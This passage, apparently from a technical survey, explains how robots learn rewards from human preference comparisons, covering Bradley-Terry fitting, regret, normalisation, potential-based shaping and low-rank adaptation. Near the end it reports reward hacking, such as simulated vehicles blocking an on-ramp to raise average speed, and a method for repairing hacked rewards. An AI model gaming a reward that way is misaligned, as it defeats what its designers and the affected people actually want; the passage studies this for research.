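Suppose one clip shows the delivery robot hesitating beside the door before going through it, and another shows it driving perfectly down a corridor with the door still out of sight. The first clip has the higher partial return because it includes the reward for arriving, but the second has less regret. Someone who judges the driving will pick the second clip, and an algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return will misinterpret that sensible choice.

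Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to bring people's answers closer to the formula, whereas the usual response is to look for a formula that describes people better. Their subjects first learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid, in which a vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Because the experimenters had taught everyone the rewards, they could check how well the answers fitted a formula and how well a reward learned from those answers worked.

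The researchers tried three changes. The first showed people each clip's partial return or regret. This is impossible in practice, because calculating either one requires the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. The second trained people to compute one of the two quantities, and a follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new game with a spaceship. The third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" People steered towards partial return read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and those steered towards regret read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

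| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learned reward work better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then change the game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
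| Train people, then change the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The one failure in the last column occurs because the algorithm can't infer from people's answers whether the same amount has been added to the reward at every step. When clips are equally long, that amount changes no comparison under partial return. It can still change what the robot does, because a robot that collects a little extra at every step can increase its total reward by taking longer. The algorithm can therefore learn a bad reward even when people follow the assumed formula faithfully.

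Training people also has a drawback. Those who learned to compute regret before learning the spaceship game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The untrained group's answers in that game already fitted regret fairly well, so training had less room to improve the fit.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort, so it is the most attractive change for a robotics team, but it has the weakest evidence. The experimenters excluded 33 of the 60 people in that experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The statistical tests compare answers to several hundred pairs, but only nine people per group gave those answers, so one or two unusual people could account for a small effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, with ten people per group, neither wording moved answers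 significantly towards its target. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them significantly towards regret, although its target was a different formula.

If researchers coach people on how to answer, the robot may learn what the coaching taught them to say instead of what they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person expresses their underlying reward function, not the function itself. Their experiments support this, since everyone had the same reward function and most of the changes produced learned rewards that performed better when judged by it. They also cite evidence that people alter their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, which suggests that no wording can reveal a preference without influencing the answer. Even PREDILECT's instruction to judge both comfort and progress towards the goal steers people's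 answers. By inviting people to reward progress, it also encourages the double counting that training on the task first is meant to reduce.

The reply is weaker for a robot near people, because there is no known reward function to check the learned one against. Asking which clip "reflects better decision-making" might lead a person to judge as a route planner would and choose A, the fastest way to the door, even though they would have flinched as the robot passed. It is safer to tell people which part of the run to judge, such as only what happens within the clip, than to tell them what counts as good. A team that wants to reword its question could also ask some of the same people the plain version and check whether their preferred passing distance changes. If it does, the new wording may have changed more than how people express their preferences.

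## Turning comparisons into a reward and adding it to the task reward

A learning algorithm needs a reward at every step of a run, but a comparison query only produces a choice between two clips. Turning choices into rewards requires a formula that links the rewards inside a clip to the chance that a person picks it. The algorithm can then search for the rewards that make people's choices most likely, and engineers can add these to the baseline reward.

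### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive strength w, and the chance that a person picks an option is its share of the combined strength:

P(1 over 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Rewards can be negative, so they can't serve as strengths directly. The model uses w = e^R instead, where R is the sum of the preference rewards in a clip. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^R₁ gives:

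P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The probability that a person picks one clip over another depends only on the difference between their sums. In the corridor, the clip of route B has a sum of 2 and that of route A has 0, so a person picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%. By the same formula, people pick C over A 95% of the time, C over B 73% of the time and D over B 55% of the time. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of picking the clip with the higher sum by about 2.7.

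The model treats the 12% of answers that favour A as random error. It gives the same result whether everyone in the building dislikes close passes but answers carelessly one time in eight, or one person in eight is waiting for a parcel and sincerely prefers A.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

The reward estimator is usually a neural network that takes in one step of a clip and puts out one number. A program adds up these numbers over each clip, puts the two sums into the formula and compares the resulting probability with the person's answer. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write as:

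loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all the answers. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5. The rewards with the lowest loss make the whole set of answers most probable.

Before training, the network might give every clip the same reward sum, so either answer has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If it later gives B a sum of 2 and A a sum of 0, it predicts a vote for B with probability 0.88. A vote for B then has a loss of only 0.13, while a vote for A has a loss of 2.13. After each vote, training changes the gap between the two sums in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.12 for a vote for B and 0.88 for a vote for A. Votes for B widen the gap and votes for A narrow it. If 88 out of 100 people vote for B, these updates balance at a gap of about 2, where training settles.

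If all 100 people vote for B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the fitted rewards grows, so training keeps widening the gap. Engineers can limit this by ending training early or by adding a penalty for large rewards, which is one form of regularisation.

Each answer also covers a whole clip, so it doesn't show which step earned the reward. A total of 2 could come from 0.4 at each of five steps or from 2 at the moment of passing. The network can learn which steps earned the reward only from other clips that share some of the same steps.

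### Summed reward or regret

The loss works with any formula for the probability of an answer, and Knox and colleagues dispute the usual one. They argue that people judge a clip by its regret instead of its summed reward. When the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V*(start) − [ R + V*(end) ]

V* of a state is the best return the robot could still collect from there. The regret model replaces the difference between the two clips' reward sums in the formula with the difference between their regrets.

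Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a car near a brick wall. One clip shows the car speeding towards the wall and ends before the crash. The other shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash. They suspect that most people would prefer the clip of the car that escaped.

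They tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people about the grid delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. The average loss per answer was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean the models typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 54% and 56%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, perhaps because many pairs were close.

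The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few answers to learn from. With larger sets, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs that model did worse than a robot that moves at random.

The summed-reward model remains common because it is simpler, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. V* depends on the reward the algorithm is still learning, so calculating regret exactly would mean solving the robot's whole task again each time that reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by estimating V* from policies computed in advance, which is much easier on a small grid than on a robot. Researchers can also avoid having to choose between the summed-reward and regret models by using pairs of clips that start in the same state and run to the end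 of the task. The two models then make identical predictions if the outcome of every action is certain, but people have to compare entire runs.

### The weighted sum

The simplest way to join the two rewards is to multiply the preference reward by a preference weight λ and add it to the baseline reward at every step:

r_total = r_baseline + λ · r_preference

Without discounting, the returns add up in the same way. Route B's total is 9 + 2λ, for example.

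| λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.1 | A and B |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9.2 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 13.6 | B and C |
| 5 | 10 | 19 | 21 | 18 | C |

Below λ = 0.5, the best policy takes route A, between 0.5 and 3 it takes B, and above 3 it takes C. These are the same switching points as in ALIGN-GAP's gradual handover, because a mixture with share α is equivalent to a weighted sum with λ = α / (1 − α). Route D is again an example of a policy that is not optimal at any weight.

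The range for B is wide enough that an engineer who wants B could choose λ = 1 or λ = 2 and get the same robot. But the switching points depend on the preference reward's scale and zero, which people's answers don't determine.

### What equal-length clips leave open

The scale of the fitted rewards depends on how strongly people prefer one option to the other and on how consistently they answer. To show this, we can multiply R₁ − R₂ in the formula by a consistency factor β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities, so the answers cannot determine β and the scale of the rewards separately, however many we collect. Most methods set β to 1, so differences in consistency change the scale of the rewards instead.

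Suppose a new group of judges takes more care, so that 98% of them pick B over A instead of 88%. The fitted gap doubles from 2 to 4, although these judges dislike a close pass no more than the first group did. If the other preference returns also double, the switching points fall to 0.25 and 1.5. With λ set to 2, the robot would now take the long way round, only because the judges were more careful.

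The constant, which spoiled one of the learned rewards in the grid delivery game, is a separate problem. If the estimator adds 0.3 to the preference reward at every step, every five-step clip gains 1.5, so the predicted answers and the loss stay the same. But whole runs differ in length, so A gains 2.4 points, B 3, D 4.8 and C 6.

| Route | Steps | Total at λ = 1 | Total with 0.3 added per step | Total with the average subtracted |
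|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 9.7 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 15 | 6.3 |
| D | 16 | 9.2 | 14 | 7.1 |

With the constant added, route C wins because it lasts longest. The switch from B to C happens at a constant of 0.2.

Larger constants distort the robot's behavior more. If the robot receives reward at every step, it may collect more by parking in a corner until time runs out than by delivering the parcel. A strongly negative constant favors ending the run quickly, even by a collision if the remaining steps would lose more reward than the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises in any task whose runs can have different lengths, and they report that it appeared dramatically in their own experiments. In their simplest example, a robot loses a point per step until it reaches its goal. Replacing the −1 with +1 doesn't change any of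 the comparisons, but the best policy now avoids the goal.

Adding a constant to the reward does no harm if every run has the same length, because it then changes every return by the same amount. According to Knox and colleagues, this may be one reason researchers often force tasks into a fixed length. In the corridor, a robot that reached the door after 8 steps would have to wait there, collecting reward, for as long as the slowest route would have taken.

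Knox and colleagues suggest instead fixing the reward's zero point by setting the reward after the end of a run to exactly 0 and including clips in which the run ends early. If the robot arrives after three steps of a five-step clip, a constant of 0.3 per step adds 0.9 to that clip but 1.5 to a full one. The comparison now depends on the constant, so people's answers can help to determine it. This assumes that people see the time after arrival as worth nothing, which may be wrong if the robot could use the time for another delivery.

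### Normalisation and its side effects

The more common remedy is normalisation. A program runs the reward estimator over a set of recorded steps, subtracts the average reward per step and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the reward varies. This removes any constant the estimator added. It also removes any scaling caused by more careful judges, since doubling all the rewards doubles the standard deviation too. Knox and colleagues list Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, which much of the field builds on, among the methods that normalise. Other methods limit the network's output to a fixed range or penalise large rewards. Knox and colleagues object that none of this work discusses the assumptions about people behind these choices.

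The corridor example shows what they assume. Suppose the recorded steps come from one run of each route. The four runs last 54 steps in total and earn 7.2 points of preference reward, an average of 0.13 per step. The last column of the table above shows the totals after subtracting that average from each step. B again ranks first, and would do so whether or not the estimator had added 0.3 per step, because normalisation removes that constant.

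However, subtracting the average also changes the preference returns. B's return is now 0.67 and C's is 0.33, although people prefer C to B. The subtraction takes 0.13 off the reward at every step, and C has twice as many steps as B. As a result, the robot won't take route C at any positive λ. If the recorded steps had come from the baseline policy alone, which always takes route A and earns no preference reward, the average would have been zero and the robot would still choose C above λ = 3. Whether the robot can ever take the detour therefore depends on the choice of recordings, which the people in the building were not asked about.

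Dividing by the standard deviation is less risky, because it only rescales λ. To set the zero, a designer could choose a situation with an obvious meaning, such as a robot alone in an empty corridor, and subtract the estimator's reward for that situation from every reward. Extra steps away from people would then leave the total preference reward unchanged. This adds an assumption that didn't come from people's answers, but a designer can state and defend it.

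Another approach is to give the preference reward a fixed share of the total. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) do this for simulated care tasks, such as feeding someone or washing their arm, using preference rewards written by hand instead of learned. By default, the robot earns the full amount while its contact force is between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and its speed is between 6 and 14 centimetres per second, and less outside those ranges. It also loses a little each time it makes a new contact. Each simulated person has their own ranges and weights, and the program rescales the weights so that the largest possible preference reward is the same for everyone.

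Hinckeldey and colleagues set this budget at 40–50% of the maximum attainable reward per step, but their figures for whole runs don't quite match that range. For scratching and bed bathing, preferences make up half of the combined maximum. For the other three tasks, preferences add 40% to the task maximum, which makes them 29% of the combined maximum.

Changing the preference share of the combined maximum from 40% to 50% can change the robot's route. In the corridor, the highest task return is 10 and the highest preference return is 3. A 40% share requires λ = 2.2, which gives route B, while a 50% share requires λ = 3.3, which gives route C. A budget based on maximums also leaves out how much each reward varies between the robot's available policies, and that variation determines the choice.

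A fixed budget also doesn't help a robot please people it hasn't trained with. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with the five simulated partners who cared most about speed, then tested them with 625 others. The robots did noticeably worse with the new partners, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to those partners' preferences. The test was deliberately hard, and the gap shrank considerably when the training partners were more varied.

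### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Since a badly scaled preference reward can spoil the task, it is natural to look for an added reward that can't. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one exists. It is called potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

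F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof consists of adding up the extra reward over a run of T steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

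*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same result for single decisions. Shaping lowers the best return obtainable after an action by Φ(s). This amount is the same for every action in state s, so the best action does not change.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is set to zero at the end of a run. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential. Suppose the potential is −2 close to a person and the robot hands its parcel over at that distance. The run ends before the robot can recover the 2 points, so it has a reason to deliver somewhere else. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that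 this is common, because researchers often cut training into runs of limited length that can stop in any state. The original theorem covers tasks that continue forever and didn't include the condition, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017).

The same cancellation prevents potential-based shaping from expressing a preference. Suppose an engineer wants the delivery robot to keep its distance and sets the potential to −2 at 0.4 m from the person, −1 at 0.9 m and 0 far away. Without discounting, a robot on route A loses 2 points as it approaches the person and gains 2 as it leaves. On route B it loses 1 and gains 1. All four routes keep their original returns, so A still has the highest, and a larger potential would cancel in the same way.

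Discounting doesn't change this either. With γ = 0.99, the reward is −1.98 for the approach on route A, +0.02 for each further step beside the person, and +2 for the departure. These rewards sum to exactly zero when discounted to the moment of approach.

The theorem also shows that no other bonus based only on the robot's transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. A designer who wants the robot to change its route for people's sake therefore can't also guarantee that its best policy for the task stays the same.

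Soualhi and colleagues' hand-written zone term looks like a counterexample. It also subtracts points as the robot enters someone's space and adds points as it leaves, yet the robot learned to keep much further away. The penalties and rewards may not cancel exactly, or the term may have changed which policy the training found without changing which policy is best.

### What shaping does to learning

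Training can find different policies because a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy step by step rather than comparing all the finished policies. A good potential gives the robot useful feedback long before it first reaches the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this helps in 160 training runs on small grids. The simulated robot saw only nearby squares and had to find the single gap in a line of lava or a wall. It earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ended the attempt.

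On the lava grid, the final success rate averaged 76% without shaping. With a potential based on the length of the shortest open path to the goal, it rose to 93%, and the robot also learned faster. With a potential based on straight-line distance, it was 61%, although the difference from no shaping was not significant in the paper's test of learning speed. Straight-line distance does not account for the lava, so it often draws the robot towards the barrier and away from the gap.

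The experiment also included a bonus that broke the rule by rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal without penalizing it for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, because the robot could keep collecting the bonus by going back and forth. A preference reward with the same flaw would have a similar effect. If the delivery robot earned points for backing away from a person and lost none for approaching, it could keep earning points by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

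Even correct shaping made early training more dangerous. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of runs ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The potential was negative everywhere except in the final states, where it had to be zero, so stepping into lava brought an immediate gain. Halfway to the goal, that step earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The shaping rewards still cancel over a full run, so the best policy never enters lava, but a robot that has just started learning can't yet estimate their full sum well.

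The corridor potential has the same problem. If a collision ends the run, the robot gets its 2 points back at the moment it hits the person. The ordinary collision penalty may outweigh this, and nobody gets hurt in simulation. But an engineer training a robot near real people should check the reward for the collision step as well as the best policy.

### When people judge by what comes next

The shaping theorem also applies to the dispute over regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. Suppose again that every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting. A person who judges by regret then credits each step with its reward plus the change in V*, the best return still obtainable. This change is a potential-based term, and V* is zero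 once a run is over. An estimator that sees the states before and after each step can therefore learn a distorted reward that still has the right best policy, provided it also gets the constant right.

The cancellation fails if people credit a clip for ending in a promising position without subtracting how promising its starting position was. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If all the queries compare single steps from the same starting state, the standard method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

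One example has three states. A robot waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal where it earns a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, usually for a long time. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of M, staying there forever can become the best policy under the learned reward. The robot then loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

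In the corridor, someone may prefer clips that end with the robot close to the wall, because this usually means it is about to let them pass. If the estimator assigns reward to being close to the wall regardless of whether anyone is passing, the robot earns reward by staying there after the person has gone. The baseline reward for reaching the door counteracts this, but less so as λ increases.

Real people seem to fall between the harmless case and the harmful one. When Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights to their 1,812 answers, the value of the final state counted 0.94 times as much as the summed reward, and the value of the starting state counted −0.53 times as much. The regret model sets that second weight at −1, so people only partly subtracted how good the situation had been at the start. A team could check for the problem by running the robot for much longer than the clips lasted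 and looking for places where it lingers.

### Adding reasons and regularisation

Nayak and colleagues tested most of these steps together in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a robot that drove to a goal across simulated off-road terrain. Their dataset contained human answers to 350 queries, and they used 90% for training and the rest for validation. Each query showed two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. The person chose a clip and could also select one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

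A small neural network learns from these answers by minimising a sum of three losses:

L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

L_pref is the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley-Terry model. L_reason measures how badly the network predicts the reasons for the preferred clip. The reward and the predicted reasons come from the same internal features, so training on reasons also changes the reward. The regularisation loss, L_reg, penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Nayak and colleagues include it because comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step. After training, they freeze the network, normalise both its reward and the task reward, and combine the two with λ = 0.1 or 0.2.

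In the main comparison, the success rate rose from 67.5% with the task reward alone to 77.5% with the preference reward added at λ = 0.2. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision. Average path length fell slightly, from 11.02 to 10.92. The paper describes 30 runs per method across four scenes. If 30 is the total, a difference of ten percentage points is only three runs.

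The team also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. Three annotators compared matched trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The last column shows how often they preferred each policy.

| Losses used | Success at λ = 0.1 | Success at λ = 0.2 | Obstacle clearance at λ = 0.2 | Preferred by annotators at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
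| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

With a reward learned from choices alone, the robot's success rates were slightly below the 67.5% it achieved without any preference reward, and annotators seldom preferred its behaviour. Adding reasons gave better results at both weights. But with regularisation and no reasons, annotators preferred the robot's behaviour at least as often, and at λ = 0.2 its success rate was the highest. Regularisation needs no extra work from people, so a team should try it before asking for reasons.

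The reason regularisation helped is less clear. The penalty on large rewards pulls the reward's scale and constant towards particular values, but the later normalisation should largely do the same for all four versions. The penalty on sudden changes may have mattered more, or the penalties may have stopped the network from fitting chance patterns in a few hundred answers.

The full method's success rate at λ = 0.2 is 73.3% in this table and 77.5% in the main comparison, and both figures come from few runs. Its advantage over the task reward alone is somewhere between 6 and 10 points.

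The scenes contained static obstacles and no people, so nothing in them could be bothered by a close pass, step aside or change its plans. The task reward also already penalised driving close to obstacles, so people's preference for clearance supported the task: keeping farther away reduces collisions and so increases successes. In the corridor, by contrast, the robot has to give up a point of task return to pass at 0.9 m instead of 0.4 m. The experiment shows that a learned reward can help a robot with a task it hasn't yet mastered, but it doesn't test whether the weighted sum finds a good balance when satisfying people's preferences lowers the task return.

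## Changing the robot's manner without losing the task

In *FLoRA*, Marta and colleagues started with a reward network that had learned from 5,000 comparisons to value closing a drawer with a simulated robot arm. They then trained it further on 200 comparisons that reflected a user's preference for working from the right. Afterwards the network gave high rewards only in a narrow set of states. A robot that learns from this reward avoids the left side, but it may push against the table from the right and leave the drawer open.

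The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting. It happens because each weight in a network affects the reward in many states, but the loss measures errors only on the clips in the 200 comparisons, which show only some of those states. Training can therefore change the reward in the other states without increasing the loss. If the delivery robot had one network for its whole reward, comparisons about passing people could change the reward for reaching the door, even if no clip showed the door.

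Training can't damage a hand-written baseline reward in this way, because it never changes the formula. The danger arises when a single network represents both the task and the manner, as happens when engineers also use comparisons or demonstrations to teach it the task.

### A small update on top of a frozen reward

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. FLoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V:

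output = W₀x + s · U V x

V reduces the input to r numbers, and U spreads those numbers over the layer's outputs. The number r is the rank of the update, and s sets its strength. Training on new comparisons changes only U and V. The network in the paper has hidden layers of 256 units, so the matrix between two of them contains 65,536 weights, while U and V together contain 8,192 at the paper's rank of 16. U starts at zero, so the adapted reward is identical to the old one until it is trained on the first new comparisons.

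With fewer adjustable numbers, the network has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in 200 answers. At rank 1, V computes a single number from the input, and the update doesn't change the layer's output wherever that number is zero. If training made that number a measure of closeness to a person, the delivery robot's reward in an empty corridor wouldn't change. But training may not find such a measure. A low rank limits how many kinds of change the update can make, but not how large they are or where they apply.

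The strength s works much like the preference weight λ. On a simulated running animal, higher values raised the style score and lowered the task score.

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with three ways of adapting the same reward network. Fine-tuning retrains all the weights on the new comparisons. SURF also retrains them, but adds shortened clips and pairs that the network has labeled with high confidence. Co-training mixes the new comparisons with the original ones, which engineers may no longer have. The table gives average returns over five training runs on the drawer task. The style return is zero at best, because the robot loses points whenever its arm is on the left.

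| Method | Task return, 200 comparisons | Style return, 200 comparisons | Task return, 400 comparisons | Style return, 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3,506 | −126 | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2,432 | −29 | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,971 | −18 | 3,412 | −10.7 |

With 200 comparisons, fine-tuning had the best style return and FLoRA one of the worst. This style score can mislead, because an arm that waits on the right and never touches the drawer scores a perfect zero. Fine-tuning's task return was 83% of FLoRA's. Every run could have got slightly worse, or a few could have stopped closing the drawer, and the averages don't show which. The difference in task return is about 600 points, while the spread for each method is over 850, so five runs are too few to tell which method does better on the task.

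With 400 comparisons, fine-tuning had the lowest task and style returns. FLoRA had the highest task return, and SURF had a slightly better style return. The paper reports that FLoRA's combined return on this task was 19.46% higher than that of the other methods on average. The combined return is a poor measure of style, because the task returns are in the thousands and the style returns are in the tens.

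Forgetting was clearer when the arm had to press a button. After 200 comparisons, fine-tuning had a task return of 210, compared with 1,044 for FLoRA. Its style return was also worse (−22 against −13), since a robot that can no longer reach the button can't press it in the preferred way.

FLoRA and SURF can also be combined. The combination achieved a higher task return than SURF alone in all 12 simulated tests. On the drawer task with 200 comparisons, its return was 3,945, higher than that of either method alone.

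### A four-legged robot that follows a person

The Spot-Follow test is closer to the delivery robot's situation. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, had learned in simulation to follow a person from any direction. The team used 100 comparisons to teach it to stay on one side. They then ran each finished policy on the real robot for 20 episodes in a 3 m by 3 m room, with a participant standing in a different place each time. An episode counted as a success if the robot came within 0.5 m of its goal position beside the person, and as a near-collision if Spot's built-in collision avoidance took over.

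| | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65% (13 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Near-collisions | 10% (2 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |
| Average closest distance to the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

The two-episode differences between FLoRA and SURF on success, and between FLoRA and fine-tuning on near-collisions, don't mean much. The six-episode difference in near-collisions between FLoRA and SURF is more suggestive, but if the two methods were equally safe, chance would still produce a difference that large about once in 15 such tests.

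Fine-tuning's success rate is the only one too low to be due to chance, but it makes the robot seem to have forgotten more than it had. The average distance from the goal was 0.61 m, so the 18 failures must have come within about 0.68 m on average. The robot usually walked to roughly the right place and stopped a little outside the limit. SURF's five failures were much worse and must have averaged at least 3 m from the goal, which is the width of the room.

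Forgetting was clearer in a test on a real drawer, although each method had only six episodes. The new style was to close the drawer slowly. The arm moved it an average of half a millimetre with fine-tuning, 1.4 cm with SURF and 2.6 cm with FLoRA. No method closed the drawer, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

All the labels in these experiments were synthetic, meaning a program answered the comparisons instead of a person. Marta and colleagues say that answering the comparisons themselves made no difference on the real-robot tasks. They had the program score each clip by the sum of the task reward and the style reward, and answer wrongly about 10% of the time. So the network lost the task during fine-tuning even though the answers took the task into account. People who judge only the robot's manner would give the network even less information about the task.

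### Repairing a reward that may be wrong

FLoRA freezes the old reward on the assumption that it describes the task correctly, but engineers sometimes write rewards that don't. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of the cars on a highway, and the automated vehicles learned to block the on-ramp so that nobody could merge and slow the traffic. Adding a preference for smooth driving wouldn't stop them from blocking the ramp.

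Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat the hand-written reward as a proxy for what people really want and learn a correction g from comparisons:

r_repaired = r_proxy + g

The correction, g, can cancel rewards as well as add them. To collect comparisons, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs each of its recorded runs with a run from an existing reference policy, which might come from a few human demonstrations or simple rules. After each round of comparisons, the method updates g and trains a new policy.

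The loss for g has three terms:

loss = L_pref + c₁ · L⁺ + c₂ · L⁻

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the repaired reward. L⁺ covers the pairs that the proxy already ranks as the person did. It penalises the square of the total correction on both runs, so that training leaves rewards alone where they already rank the pair correctly. L⁻ covers the other pairs and penalises the correction only on the run that the person preferred. Training could fix the ranking of these pairs by raising the preferred run's reward or lowering the other's, and L⁻ favours the latter.

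The corridor example shows why that choice matters. Suppose people judge whole runs and care about manner twice as much as the table's units imply, so λ = 2 describes their verdicts. Their scores are then 10 for route A, 13 for B, 12 for C and 11.4 for D. The proxy is the task return alone, so the robot takes A. The reference policy takes C, the long way round. People prefer C to A by 2 points, but the proxy scores A 4 points higher than C, so the correction has to shift the difference by 6.

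If training adds all 6 points to C, its total becomes 12, more than B's 9, and the robot copies the reference policy's detour. If L⁻ makes training subtract the 6 points from A instead, A drops to 4 and the robot takes B, provided the correction doesn't also apply to B. In the next round, people compare B with C and mostly choose B. The proxy also ranks B above C, so L⁺ keeps the correction near zero on both routes, and the robot stays on B, the route people like best.

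This strategy relies on the proxy's rewards being too high for bad behaviour but seldom too low for good behaviour. If the proxy undervalued the best route, lowering the rewards for other routes would be a slow way to find it. The method therefore reduces c₁ and c₂ each round until the comparisons alone determine the correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems known for reward hacking: driving on the highway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, choosing insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every competing method on three of the problems, and on the highway it tied with learning the reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every competing method on all four problems, and its policies also outperformed the reference policies.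 Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one didn't change the ranking. When they replaced the three-term loss with the usual one, performance fell and became less stable, because the reward for the reference policy's mediocre actions rose too much, as it did for C above.

These results average only three training runs per problem. A program with access to the true reward supplied the answers by comparing complete runs of 100 to 5,760 steps. A person could hardly compare runs of several thousand steps carefully. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The repair had removed the faults that the first policies exploited, but others remained.

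The paper also proves that, with unlimited data and error-free answers that follow regret, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The authors call the assumption about regret strong for comparisons of whole runs. The result guarantees little when the reference policy is poor, but it would have some value for the delivery robot if the reference policy were cautious and rarely hit anyone.

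### Residual rewards on robot arms

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to a known reward, but for robots that handle objects and with the ordinary loss. The starting reward can be a formula, a program written by a language model, or a network trained on demonstrations. They treat it as a prior and use the comparisons as evidence to update it. The correction network takes the starting reward's value as one of its inputs and outputs a value between −1 and 1 at each step.

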